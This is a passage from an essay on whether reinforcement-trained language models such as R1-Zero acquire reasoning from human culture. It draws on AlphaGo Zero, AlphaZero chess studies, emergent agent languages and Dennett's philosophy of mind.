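Improvements can also build up over generations. Dev1 learned from R1-Zero's edited traces, reinforcement learning improved it into Dev2, and a fresh copy of V3-Base trained on Dev2's traces then scored higher on AIME than Dev2 itself. Useless features can spread too, as with the student that began with "Wait" when there was nothing to reconsider. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 on o3's traces, some of their shared odd vocabulary may have spread in the same way.

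One objection to calling this cultural transmission is that engineers control the process, which makes it more like breeding plants than people picking up habits from each other. This is largely true of distillation, where DeepSeek decided which traces to keep, who would rewrite them and which models would learn from them. It is less true of web text, because millions of people post model-written pages for their own reasons and nobody plans what the next base model will learn. But deliberate control does not by itself rule out cultural transmission, since people also decide what children read and reward them for imitating it.

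A more important difference is that a human learner can usually question the teacher, and a good teacher adjusts to the learner's mistakes. In ordinary distillation, the teacher model finishes its traces before the student starts training, and the student imitates them whether or not it could have followed the reasoning.

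## Machines that learned without human examples

All the reasoning models discussed so far began with human text, so none of them shows what reinforcement learning produces by itself. Some board game programs are a better test because they started with random moves and never saw a game between people.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo is a program from the company DeepMind that plays Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. The version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned to predict the moves of human experts, much as a base model learns to predict the next token. It then improved through reinforcement learning.

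In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. Its network looked at a position and output a probability *p* for each move and a forecast *v* of who would win. Before each move, a search procedure ran 1,600 simulations, using the network to explore what might follow, and produced a second set of probabilities, π, which usually favoured stronger moves. At the end of the game, the program recorded the result *z* as +1 or −1. Leaving out a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, training reduced

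loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π ln *p*

where the sum covers all the moves. The second part has the same form as the next-token loss, so the network was still learning by imitation, but it imitated its own search instead of a person. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% and the search raised it to 60%, training pulled the network's figure towards 60%. The next search then started from a better guess.

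To measure what human games contribute, the researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict moves in a collection of amateur games. They tested the networks on games between professionals:

| Network | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| Self-play for 3 days | 49.0% |
| Self-play for 40 days, with a larger network | 51.3% |

The network trained on human games predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero beat the player built on it within its first 24 hours of training. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won professional games, but in its table that network has the larger error (0.207 against 0.177). After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.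 Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and used features that people had designed by hand, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

A network that had never seen a human game chose the professional's exact move 49% of the time, on a Go board with 361 points. Some of those moves were probably obvious replies, but the overlap shows how far people and machines can converge because the same moves win. A human-looking habit, such as rechecking in a reasoning trace, is therefore weak evidence that a model copied it from people.

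AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered some human opening theory. Go players learn standard corner sequences, called joseki, and Silver and colleagues show five that appeared during self-play, including the "small avalanche" and the "knight's move pincer". After 47 hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often was one common among professionals, but it later came to prefer a previously unknown variation.

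AlphaGo Zero also learned Go concepts in a different order from people. Ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally, sometimes across the whole board, are among the first things beginners learn. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training, probably because a teacher can explain a ladder in a few sentences, while a program learning from results has to discover that a long sequence of moves forms a single pattern.

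The researchers still gave AlphaGo Zero the rules, a scoring method, the grid layout of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. Self-play produced excellent judgement about Go positions, but the researchers had already designed the search that used it. The search looks ahead by stepping through possible moves and replies. This matters for the comparison with reasoning because the search is the serial part of the program. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

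### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

DeepMind extended self-play to chess with AlphaZero, which learned without human moves, unlike the chess models that Shen and colleagues trained on human games. Chess is one of Dennett's examples of a meme, so AlphaZero got the game itself from human culture, but not the strategy players have built up over centuries.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people could learn strategy from AlphaZero. They looked for directions in its internal activity that corresponded to plans. They kept a direction only if it contained information missing from the activity that human games produced and a second AI system could learn from examples of it. They then used each remaining direction to find chess positions that showed the corresponding plan.

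Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, each tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then tried the same number of new puzzles based on the same ideas. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42%, and from 38% to 44%. Together, they solved 13 of the 52 original puzzles and 24 of the 52 new ones.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, the new puzzles may have been easier, and the study had no comparison group that practised without seeing the calculations. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space over material, then missed the move in a later puzzle on the same idea.

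The ideas were mostly unusual combinations of familiar ones. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it. Human players also do this, but here the weakened pawn structure made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. In another position, AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn near its own king, which a grandmaster called "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that human players narrow what they consider by relying on rules of thumb that AlphaZero never acquired, such as getting the king to safety early.

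So a machine can discover ideas without human examples, and people can then learn those ideas and could teach them to others. But the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers filtered out ideas that another AI system failed to learn.

### A step-by-step procedure learned from final answers

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a task in which the network has to find the serial procedure for itself. They used a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network sees a jumbled list of links that form two separate chains of equal length, followed by a starting point, and has to name the end of the chain that contains it. For example:

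- links: 1→6, 5→2, 3→8, 7→4, 8→1, 2→7
- starting point: 3
- correct answer: 6

The network can write other points first, and each one becomes part of its input for the next step. For example, "8, 1, 6" follows the chain from 3 to its end. The attempt stops as soon as the network writes either chain's end, here 6 or 4, and the reward is 1 if that end is the right one. There is no reward for the intermediate points.

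Ran-Milo and colleagues prove, under a widely accepted assumption in complexity theory, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve this task reliably for chains of every length if it has to answer immediately. It needs intermediate steps, but the reward does not determine which ones. A network that mostly moved backwards and occasionally forwards could also earn nearly full reward, as long as it stayed on the right chain until it reached the end.

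They also prove that training leads to the direct route if enough of the practice problems are easy ones, those that start near the end of a chain. The time needed for every step to go forward with probability 1 − ε grows no faster than *n*²/(*c*ε²), where *n* is the length of the chains and *c* is the share of easy problems. If every problem starts far from the end, the network's behaviour barely changes, even over a time that grows exponentially with *n*.

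A simplified calculation shows why easy problems matter so much. Suppose that the network moves forward with probability *p* at each step and otherwise jumps to a random place, after which it is equally likely to reach either end. From *k* steps away, its chance of success is

½ + ½*p*^k

If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance of success from two steps away goes from 62.5% to 68%. From 20 steps away, it goes from 50.00005% to about 50.002%. The same improvement in each step hardly affects the reward on the longer problem, so training has almost nothing to reinforce.

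The proofs don't start from nothing. They assume that the network already goes forward somewhat more often than backward, and they fix some of its weights in a helpful arrangement. The researchers dropped these assumptions in a separate set of experiments, which started from tiny random weights:

| Points in each chain | Correct answers | Problems solved by following the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
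| 8 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 12 | 99.3% | 94.2% |

In another run, the network practised only on problems that needed at most four steps, then solved every test problem, including ones that needed up to 11 steps. The network's design probably helped, because it had no information about the order of its input and could apply the same rule at every point. Larger models don't always generalise this well. When the researchers trained language models on systems of equations, practice on only very simple problems did not carry over to hard ones.

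Experiments with those language models did confirm that easy problems help. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 52.9% on hard problems after practising only on hard ones, and 96.2% after practising on a mixture. Every answer was 0 or 1, so 52.9% is little better than guessing. But the model had already learned from human text, so this result doesn't show where its step-by-step method came from.

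The experiments with random weights are good evidence that a system can learn a serial procedure without seeing anyone else use it. They don't refute Dennett's account of people, because the researchers built in the loop that he thought culture supplied. The researchers also chose the exercises, much as a schoolteacher starts with short sums, though easy problems can also turn up without a teacher.

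### Codes invented by agents

Language can also develop without human examples, at least in a simple form. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017), Mordatch and Abbeel placed simulated agents on a flat surface with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to a certain landmark. The agents shared a reward and could send each other up to 20 symbols that had no meaning at the start.

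The agents developed separate symbols for actions, landmark colours and other agents, and combined them into messages that Mordatch and Abbeel translated into phrases such as "GOTO, GREEN". The symbol for going usually came first, because the listener could start moving before it knew the destination. When there was only one landmark, the agents developed no symbol for it. When the researchers turned off the symbols and let agents see where others were looking, the agents pointed with their gaze instead. When the recipient could neither see nor hear the sender, the sender pushed the recipient to the right place.

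This resembles the first half of Dennett's story, in which people learn to ask each other for things, but the agents had no reason to use the code on themselves. Some of the code's orderly structure came from the researchers, who penalised large vocabularies and rewarded agents for correctly predicting each other's goals. They also calculated directly how each action affected the reward in the simulated world, which gives much more detailed feedback than a check on the final answer.

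Without such pressure, agents often settle on codes that work but don't resemble human language. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017) describes a question-and-answer game in which two agents, each with 64 symbols, solved every case they had trained on but only 25.6% of new ones. In another setting, they developed a compositional code, which builds messages from reusable parts, and solved 74.4% of the new cases.

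Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) found in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* that the codes that agents invent can handle new combinations without being compositional, as long as the agents train on enough variety. But new learners picked up the more compositional codes more easily, even when their networks were designed differently from those of the original agents. This suggests that some of the structure of human language comes from having to pass from one learner to the next. A single model trained by reinforcement learning doesn't have to pass its language on to new learners, which may be one reason its wording can drift.

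### Why "zero data" language models are different

Some recent methods for training language models are described as using "zero data". *Absolute Zero* (2025) is an example, but it begins with a pretrained model, so "zero" applies only to the later stage of training. R1-Zero also began with a pretrained model, but AlphaGo Zero did not.

This difference has a practical reason. When two random players finish a game of Go, one of them wins, so self-play produces something to reinforce from the first game. The graph task is similar, because a guess is right half the time. But suppose a language model with random weights chooses among 100,000 tokens, and a correct answer requires five particular tokens at a fixed place in the output. The model would produce them there about once in 10²⁵ attempts, so training would have nothing to reinforce. Pretraining makes correct answers common enough for reinforcement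 learning to begin.

Games are also unusually well suited to learning from results. The rules are complete, a computer can simulate millions of games, and a system that plays against itself faces an opponent that improves at the same rate, which keeps the difficulty about right. Few subjects that people reason about have these advantages. Diagnosing an illness or judging a legal argument requires facts that self-play could not supply. These experiments are strong evidence that reinforcement can produce skills, and even simple serial procedures, without human examples. But each system learned a single task, and none shows that general reasoning could develop the same way.

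## Whether reasoning grown by reinforcement is still installed by culture

The small network that learned to follow chains of links developed a working serial procedure without being shown one. Dennett holds that deliberate thought is a virtual machine running on a brain that works quite differently, and that people get this machine from their culture. The network's case separates these two claims, since a reasoning model could fit either without fitting the other.

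### Virtual machines with and without a culture

Whether a reasoning trace is a virtual machine depends on how it works, not on its history. Suppose a model has written "7 × 12 = 84" and must next subtract 15, but someone changes the 84 to 94 before it continues. If it answers 79, it computed its next state from the written number by a rule, as a calculator program does. If it still answers 69, it did not use the written number. Traces seem to work as virtual machines on some problems but not others. The chain-following network wrote one link after another and solved problems longer than any it had trained on. DeepSeek-R1 worked out the right letters in a cipher question but then misspelled its answer, so its written steps did not determine the result.

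Dennett, in *Julian Jaynes's Software Archeology* (1986), treats the machine and its origin separately. The psychologist Julian Jaynes had dated human consciousness to the second millennium BC and tied his theory to the structure of the brain. Dennett sets the anatomy aside because he thinks Jaynes was really describing a virtual machine. The brain may be the same now as thousands of years ago, but new concepts changed what people could do with it. He compares this to giving a computer the programming language LISP, which makes possible things that nobody could discover by inspecting the circuits.

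The essay says that the environment had to encourage the right concepts to develop, which is a weaker requirement than installing them. Cold weather encourages people to invent coats, and a reward for correct answers encourages a model to check its work, but neither provides an example to copy. Almost any useful habit would meet this requirement, so the stricter idea in *Consciousness Explained*, that learners get the habit from the words and practices of others, is more useful for comparing models.

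A habit can also come from culture without being a virtual machine. People pick up a regional accent from those around them, but an accent doesn't calculate anything. AlphaGo Zero's search is a virtual machine, but engineers wrote it in advance, so the program neither copied nor discovered it. The fact that a model reasons in reliable steps is therefore not evidence that it learned to do so from people.

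### Three processes of design

In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett describes three media in which designs can evolve: genes, individual brains and memes. Genetic evolution is the slowest. It suits conditions that stay the same or change predictably, and it has given animals thirst alarms, ducking reflexes, and winter coats that grow when the temperature falls. In less predictable conditions, animals do better with brains that can change during their lifetimes. Dennett calls this change "postnatal design-fixing", and it includes everything from learning to focus the eyes to learning quantum mechanics. He thinks it must work much like natural selection inside a single brain, where structures that influence behaviour compete and some mechanism removes the worse ones.

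Reinforcement learning on checkable answers most resembles change within a single brain. R1-Zero's 16 attempts at a question are the competitors, and their advantages determine which kinds of attempt become more likely. But Dennett says that genes install the weeding mechanism in an animal, whereas DeepSeek's engineers wrote R1-Zero's reward program and other people wrote the problems and reference answers. Individual learning is therefore harder to separate from culture in a reasoning model than in an animal that learns alone which berries make it ill.

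Dennett also explains how learning during a lifetime can speed up genetic evolution, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. In an example he adapts from Hinton and Nowlan, an animal's brain has ten connections, and each can be in position A or B. Only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, AAABBBAAAA, gives the animal a valuable skill, and the rest are about equally useless. To gain the skill, an animal born with BAABBBAAAA has to change one connection, while an animal born with BBBAAABBBB has to change all ten. The first animal is much more likely to find the skill by trying out changes. Such animals leave more offspring, so later generations start out closer to the skill.

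The two small models that Gandhi and colleagues trained on Countdown differed in a similar way. Qwen started out closer to useful search habits than Llama did, and it gained more from reinforcement learning. If developers keep building on base models that respond well to reinforcement learning, a kind of Baldwin effect could occur among models too.

Distillation passes on what a model has learned, so it is closer to the spread of memes than to the Baldwin effect, in which nothing an animal learns passes to its offspring.

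### Learning from reward and borrowing tools

In his 1994 lecture, Dennett arranges learners in a "Tower of Generate-and-Test". Darwinian creatures vary at birth, and only the better designs survive. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also try out actions during their lives and repeat the ones that bring rewards. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first test actions in an inner model of the world, so they can reject a dangerous action without trying it.

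Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, have inner models that include tools other people designed. Gregory pointed out that a pair of scissors is a product of intelligence and also makes its user more able to act intelligently. He called words "mind-tools" because they do the same for thinking.

R1-Zero fits several of these descriptions. It learned from rewards, like a Skinnerian creature. It discards bad ideas before acting on them, like a Popperian creature, as when it writes 82, notes that this looks wrong, and corrects it before answering. It does this using words and multiplication methods that people invented, like a Gregorian creature. AlphaGo Zero also learned from rewards and tested moves before playing them, but it had no words, and people had given it no strategies.

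In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) observes that Dennett mostly writes as if a creature could belong to only one category. Godfrey-Smith prefers nested categories, in which a Skinnerian creature is still Darwinian. Dennett's 1994 lecture supports the nested reading, since it calls Gregorian creatures a "sub-sub-subset" of Darwinian ones. If the categories are nested, learning from rewards is no evidence that a model lacks borrowed tools, because Gregorian creatures learn from rewards too.

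Godfrey-Smith adds a further category, Humean creatures, named after the philosopher David Hume. They learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell came before food. He draws on a 2013 review of invertebrate learning by Perry, Barron and Cheng, which lists predictive learning in a very wide range of animals, including a worm with 302 neurons. Trial-and-error learning appears in fewer animals, all of which can apparently also learn predictively. He warns that some of the gaps may exist only because researchers used the wrong test or never published a negative result.

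A base model is the nearest machine equivalent of a Humean creature, since it learns which tokens tend to follow which. DeepSeek then added learning from reward, so R1-Zero acquired the two abilities in the order that the animal evidence suggests. But DeepSeek had a practical reason to start with a base model, because a model with random weights would almost never have produced a correct answer to reward.

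Specialists often find it hard to separate these two kinds of learning in animals. If an animal does something, gets food, and does it again, the reward may have strengthened the action. But the animal may instead have learned that the experience of doing it predicts food. Imitation and reinforcement are also closer in language models than their names suggest. Leaving out the clip function and the KL penalty, GRPO tries to increase ρA for each attempt, where A is the advantage and ρ is the attempt's new probability divided by its old one. At the start of an update, ρ is 1 and has the same slope as ln *p*(attempt), so

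slope of ρA = A × slope of Σₜ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

The sum on the right is the next-token loss with its sign reversed. A correct attempt with an advantage of +1.73 therefore pushes the model in the same direction as imitating that attempt would, with a weight of 1.73, and a wrong attempt with an advantage of −0.58 pushes it the opposite way, with a weight of 0.58. In this sense, R1-Zero learned by copying its own successes. Reinforcement changes whose text the model copies and how much each attempt counts.

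### What people think and how they think

Culture may supply a thinker's facts and methods without supplying the mechanisms that use them. *Testing cognitive gadgets* (Heyes, 2019) distinguishes the grist of thought, such as technologies, practices and ideas, from the mills that process it. A recipe is grist, while the ability to read one is a mill, and people get both from others. Heyes defends the view that distinctively human ways of thinking are products of cultural evolution. Dennett similarly holds that people acquire serial thought itself from their culture, not just the topics they think about.

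For a language model, the fact that 7 × 12 is 84 is grist, the material it reasons with. A habit of rechecking that works in algebra, programming and geometry is more like a mill, a way of processing that material. The formula for a slope is somewhere in between, because a pupil can memorise it as a fact or use it without thinking as a way of working.

The experiments suggest that text can teach both narrow procedures and general ways of working. The documents that Ruis and colleagues found most influential taught narrow procedures. Li, Cao and colleagues found that shuffling the steps in reasoning traces harmed their student model more than making most of the digits wrong, so the student was apparently learning how to organise its work more than any particular sums. Dialogues about number puzzles later helped a model recognise false headlines, which also suggests that it learned a general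 way of working, though this was a single result with a small model.

Heyes also argues that intelligent design has mattered more in forming grist than mills. People deliberately improve tools and theories, but they have done less to design the ways of thinking they pass on. In reasoning models, this is partly reversed. Engineers designed the feedback loop and the training algorithm, and DeepSeek also designed a way of thinking when it chose traces with reflection and checking for R1 to imitate. The base model, by contrast, learned its facts from web text written mostly by people who did not know they were training a model.

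### Four tests

Four tests make the question of whether culture installed a learner's reasoning more precise. The parts test is about where the learner's words, methods and habits came from. The process test is about how the learner got them, for example by copying other people or by experimenting alone. The standard test is about what determined which habits lasted. The sharing test is about whether other learners can acquire the result.

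| | Parts | Process | Standard | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Mostly human text | Imitation | Accurate prediction of the text | Yes, from what it writes |
| R1-Zero | Mostly human text, by way of its base model | Reinforcement of its own attempts | Correct answers and the right format | Yes, V3-Base learned from its edited traces |
| Heavily drifted model | Human words with altered meanings, perhaps some new notation | Reinforcement of its own attempts | Correct answers | Uncertain, since people cannot follow it but other models might copy it |
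| Distilled model | Another model's traces, on top of its own pretraining | Imitation | The teacher's rewards and the developers' choice of traces | Yes, from what it writes |
| Person trained in mathematics | Teachers, books and colleagues, plus some personal discoveries | Instruction, imitation and practice | Correct answers and other people's approval | Yes, by teaching |

The tests are not equally important. The parts and process tests directly concern Dennett's idea that learners get a habit from others. The standard test matters because he counts the reactions of teachers and listeners among the means of transmission. The sharing test matters because a meme has to spread, but a habit that nobody else can learn may still have come from other people, just as the last speaker of a language learned it from her parents.

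By these tests, the base model is in some ways more cultural than the mathematician, who has worked out at least a few things alone. But it doesn't resemble a person brought up in a culture, who picks up the habits of a few teachers. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes pure language models as models of a whole society's language. He calls them "agent smoothies" because they blend millions of writers with different outlooks, and says they lack lasting memories, stable goals and a single point of view. Reinforcement learning may make one of the model's many ways of working dominant, somewhat as schooling does.

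The heavily drifted model is partly hypothetical, because known examples of drift are mostly mild or limited to scattered passages. The distilled model's immediate teacher is a machine, so whether it passes the process test depends on whether "others" must be people. Most of what it copies can be traced back to human writing, though.

### The case for yes

People contributed to almost every stage of R1-Zero's training. They wrote most of the text from which its base model learned words, arithmetic, and remarks such as "this looks wrong". They also wrote the mathematics problems, the reference answers, the tests for computer programs, and the prompt, which describes an assistant that thinks before it answers. Dennett counts reinforcement as a means of cultural transmission, and an automatic check can apply a human standard without a human present, as when a machine marks a multiple-choice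 exam. Dennett says human brains are powerful because they use methods and information from millions of other brains, and this is at least as true of R1-Zero as of any person.

One objection is that the same reasoning would make AlphaGo Zero's skill at Go cultural, because people wrote the rules and DeepMind chose to reward winning. Culture would then have installed even the corner variation that no professional was known to have played, along with the skills of nearly every machine that learns, since people nearly always choose the goal.

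In his essay on Jaynes, Dennett argues that some things, such as money and baseball, cannot exist before people have the concepts of them. This partly supports the wider use of the label, because winning at Go is similar. A machine could push stones around a board in a world without the game, but it could not win. AlphaGo Zero's achievements therefore depend on culture for their meaning, and so does a correct answer to an olympiad problem.

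But this doesn't show that the skill came from culture. Suppose someone finds a Go set and a rulebook and plays alone for years. Other people provided the game, but the player worked out most of the strategy. AlphaGo Zero was in roughly this position. R1-Zero was more like someone who had also read every book on Go before playing. The parts test separates the two cases, so anyone arguing that culture still installs the reasoning should rely on the words and methods R1-Zero inherited, and give up the argument from problems and answer keys.

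The narrower argument is strong for anything the base model already did fairly often, but less conclusive for habits that were rare before reinforcement. A model might have found such a habit for itself, as AlphaGo Zero did with some professional moves, even if its training text contained examples of it.

### Cultural technologies

The claim that language models are "cultural technologies" concerns a different question from whether culture installs their reasoning, though it sounds like a yes. In 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell and his colleagues Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that people should think of large language models as cultural and social technologies rather than as autonomous agents on the way to general intelligence. Farrell explains the view in a later blog post, *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* He traces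 it to Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, who compared the models to writing, print, libraries and internet search. Like these, the models organise and pass on knowledge that people gathered by exploring the world. Farrell and Shalizi also compare them to markets and bureaucracies, which work by greatly simplifying complicated information.

Farrell and his colleagues mainly describe what models do for human culture, not where R1-Zero's habits came from. A library is also a cultural technology, but culture has not installed reasoning in it. Someone could therefore accept their description and still believe that reinforcement gave R1-Zero some habits of its own.

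Reinforcement learning bears more directly on the same view's claims about discovery. According to Farrell's post, its supporters think that models are poor at useful innovation because they have no direct feedback from the physical world, and that children are better at discovering new causes. Reinforcement learning provides only limited feedback. When DeepSeek ran R1-Zero's programs against tests, the results showed whether the code worked, which the model could not have learned just by predicting text. Checking its answers against an answer key could only give the model information that somebody already had, although its route to the answer might still have been new. Neither check involved experiments on physical objects, so R1-Zero is weak evidence against the claim about discovering causes.

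### The case for no

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data can take AI only so far. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own interactions with the world. They doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and they warn that a system trained to imitate people may inherit their mistakes. A system trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago, for example, might have explained physical events in terms of spirits. This is a forecast of how AI could come to reason, so it does not settle how much of R1-Zero's reasoning came from people.

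The process test gives the first reason to answer no for R1-Zero itself. Once reinforcement started, no human text served as a target. The model copied its own successful attempts, and nobody commented on its wording. It also couldn't learn from anyone else's attempts. Dennett suggests that chimpanzees understand so little partly because they "never get to compare notes", and he sees science as a way of making mistakes in public so that others can help correct them. None of R1-Zero's 16 attempts at a question could draw on the others, because GRPO compares only their scores. If separate runs also drift towards wording that other models and people can't follow, the result looks more like a private habit than a shared practice.

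People also refine on their own what others have taught them. A pupil may learn long division from a teacher and then practise on hundreds of sums marked only right or wrong. The pupil drops some steps and finds a few shortcuts, but most people would still say the method came from school.

Inner speech is an even closer comparison. Young children often talk to themselves. In Buckner's account of the debate, the psychologist Jean Piaget saw this as a dead end that disappears as children learn to communicate properly, while Lev Vygotsky thought it helped them control what they were doing. A child tying a shoe can remember the steps with a nursery rhyme about rabbit ears. Vygotsky held that such speech fades to muttering and then becomes silent, but still helps adults think. If he was right, words learned from other people normally become private, so we can't conclude that a habit has stopped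 being cultural just because it is private.

Dennett's reply about Brother John supports the same conclusion. If the monk's earlier learning through language explains what he could do without it, a model that no longer writes ordinary sentences could still be relying on what it learned from them. But if the influence of past learning never ends, no amount of reinforcement could make a model's reasoning non-cultural. Dennett avoids this problem for people by suggesting that wordless thought may be possible only for brief periods. The comparison with Brother John would not fit a model that drifted for a very long time, kept improving, and could no longer use the human methods it began with.

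Social life also limits how far a person's private methods can drift. A teacher can ask a pupil to explain a shortcut, and a mathematician has to present a proof that colleagues can follow. R1-Zero received no such requests. People usually alternate private practice with conversation, so the comparison with schooling works best for a model that periodically returns to human language. R1-Zero still wrote mostly in familiar words and used recognisable mathematics, so saying that culture did not install its reasoning goes too far. That claim would be more convincing for the heavily drifted model, especially if nobody could learn its notation.

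### The case for a mixed answer

The answer is also mixed for Dennett's story of the lone questioner. The words and the habit of answering came from other people, but the questioner discovered, without copying anyone, that it helped to ask aloud when alone. Asking aloud when alone became fully cultural only when others learned it. Every cultural practice has to begin with someone who did not get it from anybody else, so an account of culture needs individual discovery as well as copying.

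DeepSeek's training followed a similar sequence. The model learned habits from text, practiced them under reinforcement learning, and produced traces that were edited and used to train a fresh copy of the base model. On this view, R1-Zero's words and basic methods were installed by culture, while the frequency and arrangement of its habits come largely from its own practice. A student model then acquires all of these by copying.

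The anthropologist Dan Sperber's work gives another reason to expect a mixture. According to Farrell's post, Sperber thinks that people reshape what they hear, and he rejects the idea that culture consists of memes that people copy and select in a Darwinian process. As a story passes from one person to another, for example, it loses its awkward features and moves towards what listeners expect. If he is right, human learners also rebuild much of what they get from others, so a pupil learning a method differs less from a model that rebuilds one under reward. Models may similarly converge on rechecking because it works, even if their teachers' traces contain different versions of it.

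The mixed answer may only relabel the facts. Everyone can agree that pretraining came first, reinforcement second and distillation third, and calling these stages "cultural", "individual" and "cultural again" yields no predictions by itself. This objection is correct if people apply the label "cultural" to every system that has ever had contact with humans.

But the label does exclude some cases. AlphaGo Zero did not start from human strategy, and an ordinary base model has not been tuned through its own attempts. If DeepSeek had deleted R1-Zero and all its traces, nothing would have passed to another learner. The three parts of the answer also lead to different predictions. Habits that come from text should change when the text changes, as happened when extra training on pages rich in checking and backtracking helped Llama catch up with Qwen. Habits that come from individual tuning should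 differ between runs that start from the same model. Habits that models pass on should include useless quirks as well as useful methods.

These expectations do not settle whether a distilled model belongs to a culture, because people who agree about how its habits began and spread could still disagree about what counts as culture. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby, in Farrell's summary, argues that language models already produce culture, although they have no intentions, and that impersonal systems such as language shape people too. Someone who agrees might count a notation that only models could read as cultural once one model had learned it from another. Others think that culture requires people who can understand and criticise what they pass on, and they would regard the notation as a useful code that had spread between machines.
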